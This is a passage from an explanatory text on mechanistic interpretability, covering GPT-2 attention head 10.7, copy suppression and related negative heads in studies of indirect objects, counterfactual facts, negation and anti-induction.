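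Wang and colleagues offered hedging explicitly as speculation and ran no experiment to test it, though later researchers did.

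## Copy suppression as the mechanism

Hedging could explain why training keeps head 10.7, but not how the head lowers "Mary" rather than "John". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the head on ordinary web text, where few sentences have two names and an indirect object. They concluded that the head has one main function across such text, and that lowering "Mary" in the store sentence is a special case of it.

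### The three steps

Their opening example is the phrase "All's fair in love and war". At "and", GPT-2 small has to predict "war". Three things happen on the way:

1. *Prior copying.* Components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. *Attention.* Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love", because the residual stream at "and" now points towards "love" as the next word.
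3. *Suppression.* The head writes a vector against the output vector for "love", which lowers that word's logit.

Without head 10.7, the model continues the phrase with a second "love".

McDougall and colleagues call this sequence *copy suppression*, a name that applies only when all three steps occur. A head that lowered the logit of a word that had not yet appeared would not qualify, because there would be no copy to suppress. Copying also seems to come before suppression during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that in the Pythia models, heads that copy the repeated name act early in training, and a head that lowers that name's logit develops later.

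None of the three steps involves "war", whose probability rises only because softmax makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that before the head writes, the model gives "love" a probability of 40%, "war" 30%, and all other words together 30%. Lowering the logit of "love" by 2 cuts its probability to about 8% and raises that of "war" to 46%. The other words also rise to 46% in total, so the head doesn't raise "war" relative to any word except "love".

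The examples from web text follow the same pattern. In "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess passwords", the wrong candidate for the word after "easy-to-guess" is a second "Adobe". In a passage about someone who "successfully stopped cocaine and alcohol", the wrong candidate is a second "cocaine". In both cases head 10.7 lowers the repeated word's score, and the loss falls. In the store sentence, the copied word, "Mary", is correct, so the same steps lower the score of the right answer.

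### What the head writes

To check the third step, McDougall and colleagues multiplied out the head's OV circuit for every token in the vocabulary at once:

OV table = W_U × W_OV × MLP0(W_E)

The product is easiest to read from right to left. W_E holds the embedding of each token, the vector that represents it at the start of the model. MLP0 is the first layer's MLP, and its output for a token serves here as that token's vector. W_OV turns this vector into what head 10.7 would write if it attended only to that token, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns the result into a change in every logit. The resulting table has about 50,000 rows and as many columns. The column for "love" shows how much each logit would change, apart from the final rescaling, if the head put all its attention on "love". Its diagonal entry is the change in the logit of "love" itself.

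The path includes the first MLP because of a quirk of GPT-2 small, whose later layers seem to read a token's identity mainly from that MLP's output rather than from the original embedding. When the researchers deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, the average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. They call the vector that the later layers use the *effective embedding*.

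If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entry should be among the most negative in its column. It was one of the ten most negative for 84.70% of the vocabulary, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. Wang and colleagues had done a similar calculation for their negative copy score, but only with names. The larger table shows that the head's suppression is not limited to names.

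The table describes an artificial case where the head attends to a single position and that position carries information about only one token. The researchers also ran a more realistic test on OpenWebText, an open re-creation of GPT-2's training data. They took every case in a sample where head 10.7 gave a source token more than 10% of its attention, and ranked all tokens by how much the resulting output lowered them. The source token was among the ten lowest in 78.24% of cases, not far below the figure from the weights.

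The tokens that escape suppression are largely function words. The least suppressed include "of", "that", "their", "the", "in", "to" and "it". By a somewhat looser criterion than the bottom ten, 3,724 tokens, or about 7% of the vocabulary, count as not suppressed. A random sample of these contained few nouns and many connectives, adverbs and similar words, such as "Before", "plainly" and "utterly". Function words make up a large part of any English text, so this exception matters more than it would if all tokens were equally common.

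### Related words

The head also lowers words that are close to the source token without being identical to it. In 42.00% of the pairs of source and destination tokens that McDougall and colleagues examined, the source token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. They looked at which token came first in these cases and found that 90% of the time it was a relative of the source, meaning one of the following:

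- the same word with different capitalisation, or with a space in front
- its singular or plural
- another word from the same root, such as "drive" and "driver"
- a variant that arises from how the tokeniser splits words, such as "keley" and "Berkeley"

For example, when a passage about "America's private prisons" reached "the biggest private", the head attended to "prisons" and most strongly suppressed "prison". If these pairs come from the same sample as the 78.24% figure, the source token itself was the most suppressed token only about 36% of the time.

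Some suppression of related words would happen even if the head only wrote against the source token, because related words have similar output vectors. The average cosine similarity between the source and its most suppressed relative was 0.520, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. At that similarity, a vector pointing exactly against "prisons" would lower "prison" only about half as much, assuming the two output vectors have similar lengths. To lower "prison" more, the head's output has to contain something besides the negative of the source token's vector.

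McDougall and colleagues therefore suggest that the algorithm is *semantic copy suppression*, which lowers the whole family of related tokens. The term "semantic" is broader than their rules, which cover forms of the same word but not synonyms, so lowering "jail" after attending to "prison" would not count.

### Where the head attends

The second step requires the head to attend to a word because the model is about to predict it. The corresponding calculation uses the QK circuit:

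QK table = W_U × W_QK × MLP0(W_E)

Each row stands for a query and each column for a key. The row for "love" uses the output vector for "love" as the residual stream at the current position, as if the stream contained only a prediction of "love". Its entries are the attention scores that this query would give each token if that token appeared earlier in the text. The researchers scaled all the vectors to the same length to imitate the normalisation before the layer, and left out the bias terms, which made little difference.

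For 95.72% of tokens, the diagonal entry was the largest in its row, meaning that a query that predicts the token matches that same token better than any other in the vocabulary.

This result alone does not establish the second step, because GPT-2 small has *tied embeddings*, meaning that it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits. The vector that represents "love" as an input therefore also raises the logit of "love" as an output. As a result, a large diagonal could come from a head that attends from a token to earlier copies of the same token, as the duplicate token heads in the indirect-object circuit do when they attend from the second "John" to the first. In "All's fair in love and", such a head would attend from "and" to any earlier "and", whereas head 10.7 is supposed to attend to "love".

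As a control, McDougall and colleagues built the queries from effective embeddings, which represent the token that the model has just read. A head that matches duplicates should do well with these queries, and a head that responds to predictions should do worse. For head 10.7, the median rank of the matching token was 1 with queries built from output vectors and between 64 and 79 with queries built from embeddings, depending on the choice of vectors. Head 3.0, a duplicate token head, showed the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2 for embedding queries and about 1,900 for output vectors. The name movers did poorly throughout, with a best median rank of 561.

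So head 10.7's attention depends much more on what the model is about to predict than on what it has just read. But a rank of 79 is still within the top 0.2% of the vocabulary, so the head's weights still do some matching of like with like.

### Why the head attends to "Mary"

Copy suppression explains why head 10.7 attends more to "Mary" than to "John" in the store sentence, which the copy scores could not explain. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 write a vector in the direction of "Mary" to the residual stream. One layer later, head 10.7 computes its query from that stream, so it attends to "Mary" and lowers the "Mary" logit. The third name mover, 10.0, can't affect head 10.7 because they are in the same layer, but it can affect head 11.10.

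The weights support this account. For each of 141 names, McDougall and colleagues calculated what a name mover would write if it attended to that name. They then used the result as a query for a later head and ranked all 141 names by attention score. For both name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, the copied name had a median rank of 1 when the later head was 10.7 or 11.10. For every other head in the last two layers, the median rank was 30 or worse.

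They also broke down the attention that head 10.7 gives on real prompts. If q is the stream at END from which the head forms its query, and k_Mary and k_John are the streams at the first mention of each name, then the head's preference for "Mary" is:

score for Mary − score for John = q · W_QK (k_Mary − k_John)

Because q and the k vectors are sums of the outputs of earlier components, the expression splits into one term for each pair of components. The largest terms combined the output of head 9.9 or 9.6 on the query side with that of the first MLP on the key side, as expected if a copied name in the query matches the identity of the same name in the key.

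The most direct evidence came from an intervention in which the researchers replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with the name movers' output on sentences with three unrelated names. The negative heads then hardly distinguished "Mary" from the first "John". Head 10.7's attention to "Mary" was only 0.08 higher on average, and head 11.10's was 0.0006 higher.

### High-impact cases in web text

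To measure how much of the head's ordinary behavior fits the three steps, McDougall and colleagues first checked whether its direct effect was the right thing to explain. On OpenWebText, where the model's average loss is about 3.03, mean-ablating the head's direct path to the logits raised the loss by 0.0102, while ablating its indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. Most of the head's benefit is therefore direct, and half of the total reduction in loss comes from the 5% of predictions where ablating the head raises the loss most.

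The researchers took a sample from that 5% and counted a prediction as copy suppression if it met three conditions, one for each step:

1. Among the ten tokens that the model favoured most just before head 10.7 was one that had already appeared in the text.
2. That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
3. It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

The first condition relies on the *logit lens*, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model. This shows which token the model would predict if the remaining layers were skipped.

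All three conditions held in 80% of the sampled predictions. This is good evidence about how the head helps when it helps most. But the sample leaves out predictions where the head does harm, and a case counts as copy suppression even if the head was also doing something else.

In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce and reconcile several studies of what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. Their results suggest that here too, heads that favour the true answer do so through general copy suppression.

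### The ablation that keeps only copy suppression

A stricter test is to remove everything from the head except copy suppression and see how much of its effect survives. The *copy suppression-preserving ablation* trims the head's sum of attention-weighted vectors, one per source token, as follows:

1. At the current position, use the logit lens to get the model's predictions just before head 10.7.
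2. Rank the source tokens in the text by their probability in those predictions. Keep the head's vectors from the top 5%, and replace the vectors from all other source tokens with their averages.
3. Project each vector that remains onto the output vector of its own source token. Keep the projection if it points against that output vector, and otherwise discard it.
4. Use the trimmed sum in place of the head's direct contribution to the logits, and compare the model's output with its normal output.

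Step 2, the QK restriction, limits which source tokens count, and step 3, the OV restriction, limits what the head can write. In the "love and war" example, step 2 keeps the vector from "love" because the model strongly predicts "love" at "and", and it replaces the vectors from the other words with averages. Step 3 then keeps only one of the vector's 768 dimensions, the one that lowers the prediction of "love".

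The comparison in step 4 uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If p is the normal probability of a token and p′ its probability after the ablation, then:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / p′)

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Averaging it over OpenWebText gives D_CSPA for the preserving ablation, and D_MA for ordinary mean ablation of the head's direct effect. The score is:

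effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

A score of 100% would mean that removing everything the head does except copy suppression leaves the output unchanged, and a score of 0% would mean that it changes the output as much as mean-ablating the head's direct effect.

McDougall and colleagues obtained a score of 76.9% with both restrictions, 81.1% with the OV restriction alone, and 95.2% with the QK restriction alone, so most of the shortfall comes from limiting what the head writes. Semantic copy suppression probably contributes, since projecting onto "prisons" discards whatever the head wrote specifically against "prison". The restricted head kept more of the effect where the head matters most, with a score of 88.1% on the 1% of predictions that changed most under mean ablation.

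### What the 76.9% means

The 76.9% score compares two average distortions. It doesn't mean that the head performs copy suppression 76.9% of the time, or that copy suppression makes up 76.9% of its output vector. It also doesn't predict how strongly the head will act in a given sentence, and McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain that strength precisely.

The score is also higher with KL divergence than it would be with some other metrics, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits when that change is small. If the restricted head wrote exactly half of what the real head writes, the remaining error would be half as large, the KL divergence about a quarter as large, and the score about 75%. A score of 76.9% is therefore compatible with an error in the logits nearly half the size of the head's whole effect.

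The researchers also calculated the score using loss instead of KL divergence. The restricted head recovered 82% of the effect when they averaged the change in loss, but only 45% when they averaged the absolute value of the change.

In the first version, errors in opposite directions cancel. If the restricted head leaves the loss 0.2 too high on one prediction and 0.2 too low on another, the average error is zero, though both predictions are off. The second version counts both errors. Cancellation matters here because head 10.7 raises the loss on almost as many predictions as it lowers it. Most heads in the last three layers also do direct harm on more than a quarter of predictions, and heads 8.10 and 9.5 do so on the majority, though their average effect is still beneficial. Copy suppression therefore seems to account for most of head 10.7's net benefit (the 82% figure), but less than half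 of what the head does to the loss from one prediction to the next (the 45% figure).

McDougall and colleagues attribute some of the gap between KL divergence and loss to unlikely words. If the head raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1% to 0.2%, the loss falls by 0.7, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is only about 0.0004. The preserving ablation drops such effects because it keeps only source tokens that are already likely predictions, and the omission barely changes the KL score. In the 1% of predictions where the loss changes most, the absolute measure rises to 73.3%, so the weak overall result comes mainly from the many predictions where the head makes little difference.

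It is also unclear what score an unrelated head would get. The researchers applied the ablation to every head in the last three layers. Head 10.7 scored highest, but the QK and OV restrictions preserved more than 50% of the effect for many other heads. One of the two versions of this comparison also kept projections that point towards the source token, which would preserve ordinary copying as well as suppression. Still, with so many heads above 50%, the test is weaker than its scale suggests, and comparing 10.7's score with those of other heads is more informative than comparing it with zero.

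McDougall and colleagues claim that "at least" 76.9% of the head's role is copy suppression. The test does undercount in one respect, since it treats the suppression of related words as unexplained. But it could also overcount, because the high scores of other heads show that a head can keep much of its effect under these restrictions even when copy suppression isn't its main role.

The figure is the same in the 2023 preprint by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, as are the other headline results, including the 84.70% and 95.72% from the weights. The preprint's subtitle refers to "an Attention Head", while that of the version published at the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2024 refers to "a Motif in Language Model Attention Heads". The published version adds results on larger models but states that the mechanism in those models is not understood, so the detailed evidence still comes from head 10.7.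 It also moves experiments that complicate the account of what drives the head's attention from the main text to an appendix.

### The unexplained part of the query

The QK restriction keeps 95.2% of the effect, so the tokens that matter are ones the model was predicting. This doesn't show that the head attends to them because the model was predicting them, since the restriction only filters the attention pattern that the real head produced.

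To test that, McDougall and colleagues rebuilt the attention pattern from predictions alone. For each source token, they recalculated the attention score using only the part of the residual stream that lies along that token's output vector and left the head's OV circuit intact. This recovered just 25% of the head's effect on the KL divergence.

Many of the failures involved proper nouns. A capitalised word received the most attention nine times as often in the real head as in the rebuilt one. To correct this, the researchers let the query also use the output vectors of related tokens, and they fitted a scale and an offset to the attention score of every token in the vocabulary. These changes raised the rebuilt head's score to 61%. The researchers tested the improved version on text they had not used for fitting. But it has two fitted numbers per token, about 100,000 in all, so it is partly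 a record of which words the head tends to suppress and no longer a simple mechanism.

McDougall and colleagues conclude from this that the head clearly has other important functions, but also that the remaining failures are probably copy suppression that their method missed. These conclusions are hard to reconcile. To support the second, they examined the 57 predictions out of 6,000 where the corrected version still differed most from the real model. In 39 of them, the head attended most to a capitalised word. This looks more like copy suppression of names that the method missed than a separate function, but it covers only the worst 1% of cases.

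The gap on the key side is smaller. On predictions where the head was most helpful, the researchers replaced the key for a strongly attended token with the token's effective embedding, which removes whatever the position had gathered from its context. The median change in attention was −0.09, a large drop given that attention to these tokens averaged 0.21. When the key also included what the later layers compute from the token alone, the median change was only −0.06.

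The query side is the larger problem, and it appears in the indirect-object task too. The researchers split the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 into a part along Mary's output vector and a part perpendicular to it. For both name movers, the perpendicular part contributed slightly more to head 10.7's preference for "Mary". The researchers also added extra copies of 9.9's output to the stream from which the negative heads form their queries. Attention to "Mary" rose, and it also rose when they added either part alone. So the prediction of "Mary" increases attention to the name, as copy suppression requires, but so does something else that the name movers write.

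McDougall and colleagues do not know what the perpendicular part represents, but they found that it matters most on the same web text predictions where the part along the output vector matters most. If the head sometimes attended to a word for a reason unrelated to copying, we would expect cases where only the perpendicular part mattered, and these were rare. The perpendicular part therefore seems to accompany the prediction of a copied token, perhaps as a second way of encoding it.

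The S-inhibition head 8.6, which Cao and colleagues found feeding the negative name movers' queries, also influences their attention. In head 11.10, its signal acts through a few query components that respond to prepositions and verbs. Paired with a key component that responds to names, these components contribute most to the head's attention from "to" to "Mary", and ablating them shifted the attention pattern. The signal from 8.6 is evidently not enough to make head 11.10 favour "Mary", since the head stopped doing so when it lost its usual input from the name movers. The signal also reaches head 11.10 separately from the name movers, so it does not explain the perpendicular part of what the name movers write.

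## When lowering a token's score helps the task

Head 10.7 lowers the word it attends to, which hurts when that word is "Mary" in the store sentence and helps when it is "Adobe" in the web text example. A simple formula shows how the sign depends on attention. Suppose a head lowers each name's logit by s times the attention it gives that name, and changes nothing else. Then:

contribution to the logit difference = s × (attention to the wrong name − attention to the correct name)

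If s is 4 and Mary is correct, a head that gives "Mary" 0.6 of its attention and "John" 0.1 contributes −2. A head with the same OV circuit but the two weights swapped contributes +2.

### A head that lowers the wrong name

GPT-2 medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small with 24 layers of 16 heads, has a head that helps the task by lowering the score of the wrong name. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the indirect-object analysis on this model with 1,000 prompts, and the model preferred the correct name on all of them. One prompt mentions Matthew and Robert at a school and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", so the correct name is "Matthew". The circuit had the same types of head as in GPT-2 small, but its one active negative mover head, 19.1, behaved differently. It attends to the second "Robert" and lowers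 the logit of "Robert", which supports the right answer.

Merullo and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the logits by path patching, leaving the MLPs free to respond, as in the original study. Patching head 19.1 reduced the logit difference more than patching any other head, including the mover heads that copy "Matthew". The researchers also compared the head's attention to a name with the dot product of its output and that name's output vector. The more the head attended to "Robert", the more its output lowered the score of "Robert".

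The size of the patching effect depends on the replacement sentence. In the example that Merullo and colleagues use to explain their method, that sentence repeats the name "Matthew". Head 19.1's output on it would lower "Matthew", so patching it in takes away the head's help and adds about as much harm, making the drop roughly twice what removing the head would cause. The same applies to the mover heads, which would switch to copying "Robert", so 19.1's place at the top of the ranking probably doesn't depend on the choice of replacement.

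The name "negative mover head" describes what head 19.1 writes. Its direct effect on this task is positive, so it isn't a negative head in the sense of opposing the correct answer. The same is true of the heads that Dahiya and Blondin found lowering the repeated name in the Pythia models.

The difference from GPT-2 small must come from the head's attention. In the small model, the name movers' output helps direct head 10.7 to the name they have just copied. To find out what directs 19.1, Merullo and colleagues path-patched every earlier head's route into its query. Heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9 had the largest effects. These are mostly separate from the heads that control where the mover heads attend, which include 12.3 and 13.4. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 medium keeps the two signals in different subspaces of the residual stream, which would let the two types of head attend to different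 names. They think this may be a result of scale but did not test it.

The signal that the three heads send is still unclear. Heads 16.0 and 18.2 have no obvious attention pattern, and 18.9 tends to attend to the answer options in a second task, described below. Whether 19.1 performs copy suppression is therefore also unclear. Head 19.1 would be performing it if an earlier component had raised the logit of "Robert" and this partial prediction had drawn 19.1's attention to the name. The path patching can't settle this, because it shows which heads influence the query but not what they write.

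### Repairing the coloured-objects circuit

In the second task, the prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. A worked example of the same kind comes first. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of 1,000 such prompts correctly, while guessing among the three colours would have given about 33%. Every wrong answer was one of the other two colours in the question.

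Merullo and colleagues found that the model uses much the same circuit for this task as for indirect objects, with 25 of the 32 most important heads in common. One difference is that the mover heads here find the answer with the help of *content gatherer* heads in layers 11 to 13. These heads carry information about which object the question concerns to the final position.

The three inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from the repeated name in the indirect-object task, are active here too, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Patching them improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%. Head 19.1 accounts for only about 1% of the logit difference. It gives most of its attention to the first token of the prompt, which researchers often take as a sign that a head is idle, and typically less than 5% to the colours.

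At the final position, the researchers then forced each of these four heads to divide its attention equally between the two incorrect colours. They did not change the heads' weights.

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| 19.1 | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

With all four heads, the model corrected 441 of its 504 errors and made no new ones.

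Head 19.1 lowers the wrong colours' logits directly, while the inhibition heads change where the mover heads attend. After the intervention on the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their direct contribution to the correct colour roughly tripled.

The accuracies in the table reflect total effects, because every later layer responded to the changed outputs. But Merullo and colleagues also tracked direct logit attribution through the layers, and found that layer 19's attention contributed much more to the correct answer after the repair. This suggests that much of head 19.1's benefit is direct.

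The repair shows that head 19.1's OV circuit isn't specific to names or indirect objects. When the head attends to wrong colours, it lowers their scores just as it lowers the score of a wrong name. The repair doesn't show that GPT-2 medium could solve the task this well unaided, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide where the heads should attend, which is the hardest part of the task.

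Merullo and colleagues speculate that the inhibition heads fail on their own because they act too early. All three are in layers 12 and 13, where the content gatherers are still identifying the object the question is about. This can't fully explain why head 19.1 stays inactive, since that head is six layers after the last of these content gatherers.

### Two meanings of "inhibition"

Merullo and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, use "inhibition head" for a head that makes the mover heads attend less to certain tokens. Of their three inhibition heads, only 12.3 also directly lowers the logit of the token it attends to, and it does so on both tasks. This direct effect is too small to explain the gain in accuracy from the repair.

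A December 2025 paper on pruning uses the term "S-Inhibitor" for heads that lower the repeated name's logit. The similarly named S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small act mainly on later heads' attention instead. Head 19.1 would be an S-Inhibitor in the pruning paper's terminology, but in the older terminology it is a negative mover head. Path patching can distinguish the two effects because it can test a head's path to the logits and its path into the mover heads' queries separately.

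### When the copied word is false

GPT-2 small's own negative heads can also support a correct answer. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave the model prompts that state a false fact and then repeat the start of the sentence:

"Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by"

The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. On 10,000 such prompts, it ranked the false answer above the true one about 96% of the time.

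Ortu and colleagues compared each head's direct logit attribution for "Google" and "Apple". Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers from the indirect-object circuit, all favoured "Google", as did head 10.10. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 most strongly favoured "Apple", the true answer, and together made up 70% of the total contribution in its favour across all heads.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favour the true answer, "Apple", by lowering the logit of the false word, "Google". Both heads attend mainly to the false word, and their direct effects on its logit average −1.13 (head 10.7) and −1.05 (head 11.10), the lowest values of any heads in the model. Their direct effects on the true answer's logit are positive but smaller than the average for heads in their layers.

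Removing both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. This total effect agrees with the attribution. But the heads achieve little on these prompts, since the false answer nearly always wins in a normal run.

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the two heads' attention from the final position to the false word by 5, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. They had tried factors of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and kept the one that produced the most true answers. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

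This too is a total effect. The researchers changed the weights after the softmax and left the other weights alone, so the total was no longer one. A head that already gave "Google" a weight of 0.4 would get a weight of 2, which can't happen in an ordinary run. The experiment shows the direction of the heads' effect, but not how large that effect can be when the model runs unaltered.

### What replaces the lowered word

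In a replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found a problem with the GPT-2 data. All the prompts were supposed to concern facts that the model completes correctly when the false statement is absent, but only 5,179 of the 10,000 did. They built a cleaner set of 6,098 prompts and got a similar result. True answers rose from 4.98% to 46.15% of the true and false answers combined when they applied what they call "ablation", although the intervention actually strengthens the heads.

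They also replaced the repeated sentence after the false statement with a question, "What company developed iPhone?", which is harder to answer by continuing a repeated phrase. The table gives the number of prompts with each type of answer. The last column is the total minus the true and false answers.

| Prompt ending | Attention to the false word | True answer | False answer | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
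| Repeated sentence | Normal | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Multiplied by 5 | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Normal | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Multiplied by 5 | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The zeros are there because the researchers removed prompts where the unmodified model gave some other answer. On the questions, the intervention eliminated 1,996 false answers but added only 593 true ones. Dotsinski and colleagues report a true-answer rate of 94% for this condition, but this excludes the 1,403 other answers. The rate across all prompts was 64%.

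We would expect this from heads that lower one word's score without raising any particular alternative. When the score for "Google" falls far enough, the next most likely word replaces it, and that word is "Apple" only if the rest of the model has already given "Apple" a high enough score.

On the original prompts, strengthening the two heads made true answers outnumber false ones for vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecoms, but false answers remained more common in every other category. Dotsinski and colleagues point out that product names for vehicles and for computers and electronics often include the maker's name, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". In those cases, the prompt contains the true answer. These two categories supplied over half of the prompts, so the rise to 50% depends heavily on them. The researchers didn't establish whether the leaked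 answer, the subject or the wording of the prompts explains the difference between categories.

The effect also depends on the first word of the prompt. With "Review" in place of "Redefine", strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers to only 31%, compared with 50% for "Validate". The researchers did not find a similar pair of dominant suppressing heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and their interventions raised its share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

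Whether heads 10.7 and 11.10 help on these prompts depends on which answer counts as correct. If the aim is to state facts, the correct answer is "Apple". But the prompt contains the word "Redefine", so a model that follows it should arguably answer "Google". In one part of their analysis, Ortu and colleagues describe the true answer as a mistake, and they find that the model gives it more often when the two words are similar. Changing which answer counts as correct reverses the sign of the heads' direct effect, even though the heads write the same vectors.

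### Suppression that the prompt calls for

Unlike the prompts so far, a negated question requires the model to avoid a word. The right response to "What is not the capital of Spain?" is any city except Madrid, yet language models often say "Madrid". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on negated versions of questions the models had answered correctly. The models gave the same answer in 37 to 71% of cases.

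To find out how negation works when it succeeds, Yoon and colleagues looked for heads in Gemma 3-12B whose attention from the final position changed most when they added the negation. They took the top five and restored their outputs to what they had been on the original question, leaving the negation in the prompt. They measured the result with the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

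gap = log-probability of the new answer − log-probability of the original answer

shift = (gap with negation − gap after restoring) / (gap with negation − gap without negation)

A shift of 100% would undo the effect of negation on the gap. For example, if the gap is −4 on the original question and 6 on the negated one, and restoring some heads lowers the negated question's gap from 6 to 4, the shift is 20%.

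Restoring the five heads shifted the gap by an average of 21.4% over 1,540 prompt pairs, compared with 2.1% for random heads from the same layers. The log-probability of the original answer rose by 3.4, which multiplies its probability by about 30. In the smaller Gemma 3-4B, the shift was 29.5% for the selected heads and 12.0% for random ones, so the effect was less specific to the selected heads.

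These are total effects, because the layers after each restored head responded to the change. MLP neurons may have produced some of this response. Restoring 256 selected neurons shifted the gap by 24.7%, and restoring the neurons and heads together shifted it by 35.2%, less than the sum of their separate effects. This would happen if part of the heads' effect passed through the neurons, though there are other possible explanations.

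The 21.4% figure also doesn't show that the heads write against "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues selected them for how much their attention changed, not for what they wrote. A head can lower the original answer's score, compared with its score on the original question, by promoting it less. The researchers explain head 31.13 this way. It attends to words such as "Spain" that identify the answer, and its attention to these words falls from 36.3% to 8.6% when negation succeeds. If the head's output still points slightly towards "Madrid", direct logit attribution would give the head a positive score, even though restoring its output from the original question would raise the score of "Madrid" further.

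That head explains only a small part of the result, however, since restoring what it reads from the answer-related words shifted the gap by just 0.8%. Head 25.8, another of the five, comes closer to suppression. Removing its output raised the log-probability of the original answer by 1.5 and lowered that of the new one by 0.5. But Yoon and colleagues describe it as a head that promotes the answer category, because its output, when projected onto the vocabulary, supports answers of the right type, such as cities, both with and without negation. Its effect on the original answer is again a total effect and may come from later layers.

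Copy suppression can't explain the Madrid example. "Madrid" does not appear in the question, so there is no earlier copy for a head to attend to.

An instruction not to use a particular word has to contain that word. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave models the instruction "do not mention X", followed by varying amounts of other text, and measured the probability of the forbidden word. They also disabled the roughly 1,000 heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time. Disabling most heads made almost no difference, but disabling a few raised or lowered the forbidden word's logit by up to 4. A change of 4 multiplies or divides the word's odds relative to an unaffected word by about 55.

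These are also total effects, so they include any response from later layers when the researchers disabled a head. On average, the heads in the first eight layers lowered the forbidden word's score, but at least 24 layers come after them. Mann and colleagues don't state what they replaced a disabled head's output with, which makes the individual figures harder to interpret.

Some of the heads that lower the forbidden word's score might do so regardless of the instruction. A head like 10.7 would lower the score of "sheep" after "Do not mention sheep" if the model was about to repeat the word, and it might do the same after "Mention sheep". Mann and colleagues cite head 10.7 as one that lowers forbidden words, but McDougall and colleagues showed only that it lowers words the model is about to repeat. Comparing each head's direct effect on the same word with and without "not" in the instruction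 would help show whether the head responds to the instruction or only to the upcoming repetition.

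## Whether a head is negative everywhere or only on some tasks

Head 10.7 lowers the score of the right name in the store sentence and of the wrong company in the iPhone prompts. Such heads can be treated as a distinct kind, identified by what their weights do on any text. McDougall and colleagues take this view when they define negative heads as those that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular next tokens. "Negative" can also describe only a head's role on one task, which may not carry over to another. Wang's 2026 study of Pythia models defines roles this way, for a given model, task and method of scoring the answer.

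If heads that are negative on one task are negative on all of them, researchers could find them once by inspecting a model's weights. Otherwise, they have to test for negative heads again on every task.

### Anti-induction

Besides induction heads, Olsson and colleagues reported heads in large models that do the reverse, which they called "anti-copying prefix search" heads. McDougall and colleagues call this behaviour *anti-induction*. In a repeated sequence of random tokens, such as "lamp seven river cloud lamp", an induction head at the second "lamp" promotes "seven", while an anti-induction head attends to "seven" and lowers its logit. Because the sequence repeats exactly, "seven" is the correct next token, so lowering its logit hurts the prediction.

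Random tokens make a good test because they have no grammar and no story about two people, so they contain nothing that an algorithm specific to indirect objects could use.

McDougall and colleagues measured how strongly heads in models of different architectures lowered the repeated token in random sequences and how strongly they suppressed copying on the indirect-object task. Among heads with positive scores on both measures, the two scores were strongly correlated. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 scored highest on both.

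A possible explanation is copy suppression, in which induction heads in earlier layers promote "seven" and head 10.7 then attends to "seven" because the model is about to predict it. On this account, the induction heads find the repeated pattern, so head 10.7 doesn't search for it. The correlation can't rule out that head 10.7 does its own search. A more direct test would be to remove the induction heads and check whether head 10.7 still attends to "seven".

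The correlation also leaves out the heads that would be the strongest evidence against a general class of negative heads. A head that suppressed names but promoted repeated random tokens would have one negative and one positive score, so the comparison would exclude it. The two tasks are also alike in an important way, because in both the correct answer is already in the text and other parts of the model are promoting it. Head 10.7 evidently does the same thing in two very different settings, but it doesn't lower the correct answer's score everywhere, since it reduces the average loss on ordinary web text.

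The evidence from other models is weaker. McDougall and colleagues repeated their QK-circuit test, which uses only the weights, on every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three with the most negative direct logit attribution on the indirect-object task, so the test picked out heads that lower the correct name. But head 19.1 helps on the same task by lowering the wrong name, so suppression in this model doesn't seem to always work against the correct answer. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models.

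### Labelling heads from their weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, take the idea of a fixed kind further. Their method, MAPS, labels a head without running the model on any prompt. It uses the OV circuit alone and works as follows:

1. Choose a relation and collect pairs of single tokens that express it, such as "France" and "Paris" for countries and capitals. For copying names, pair each name with itself.
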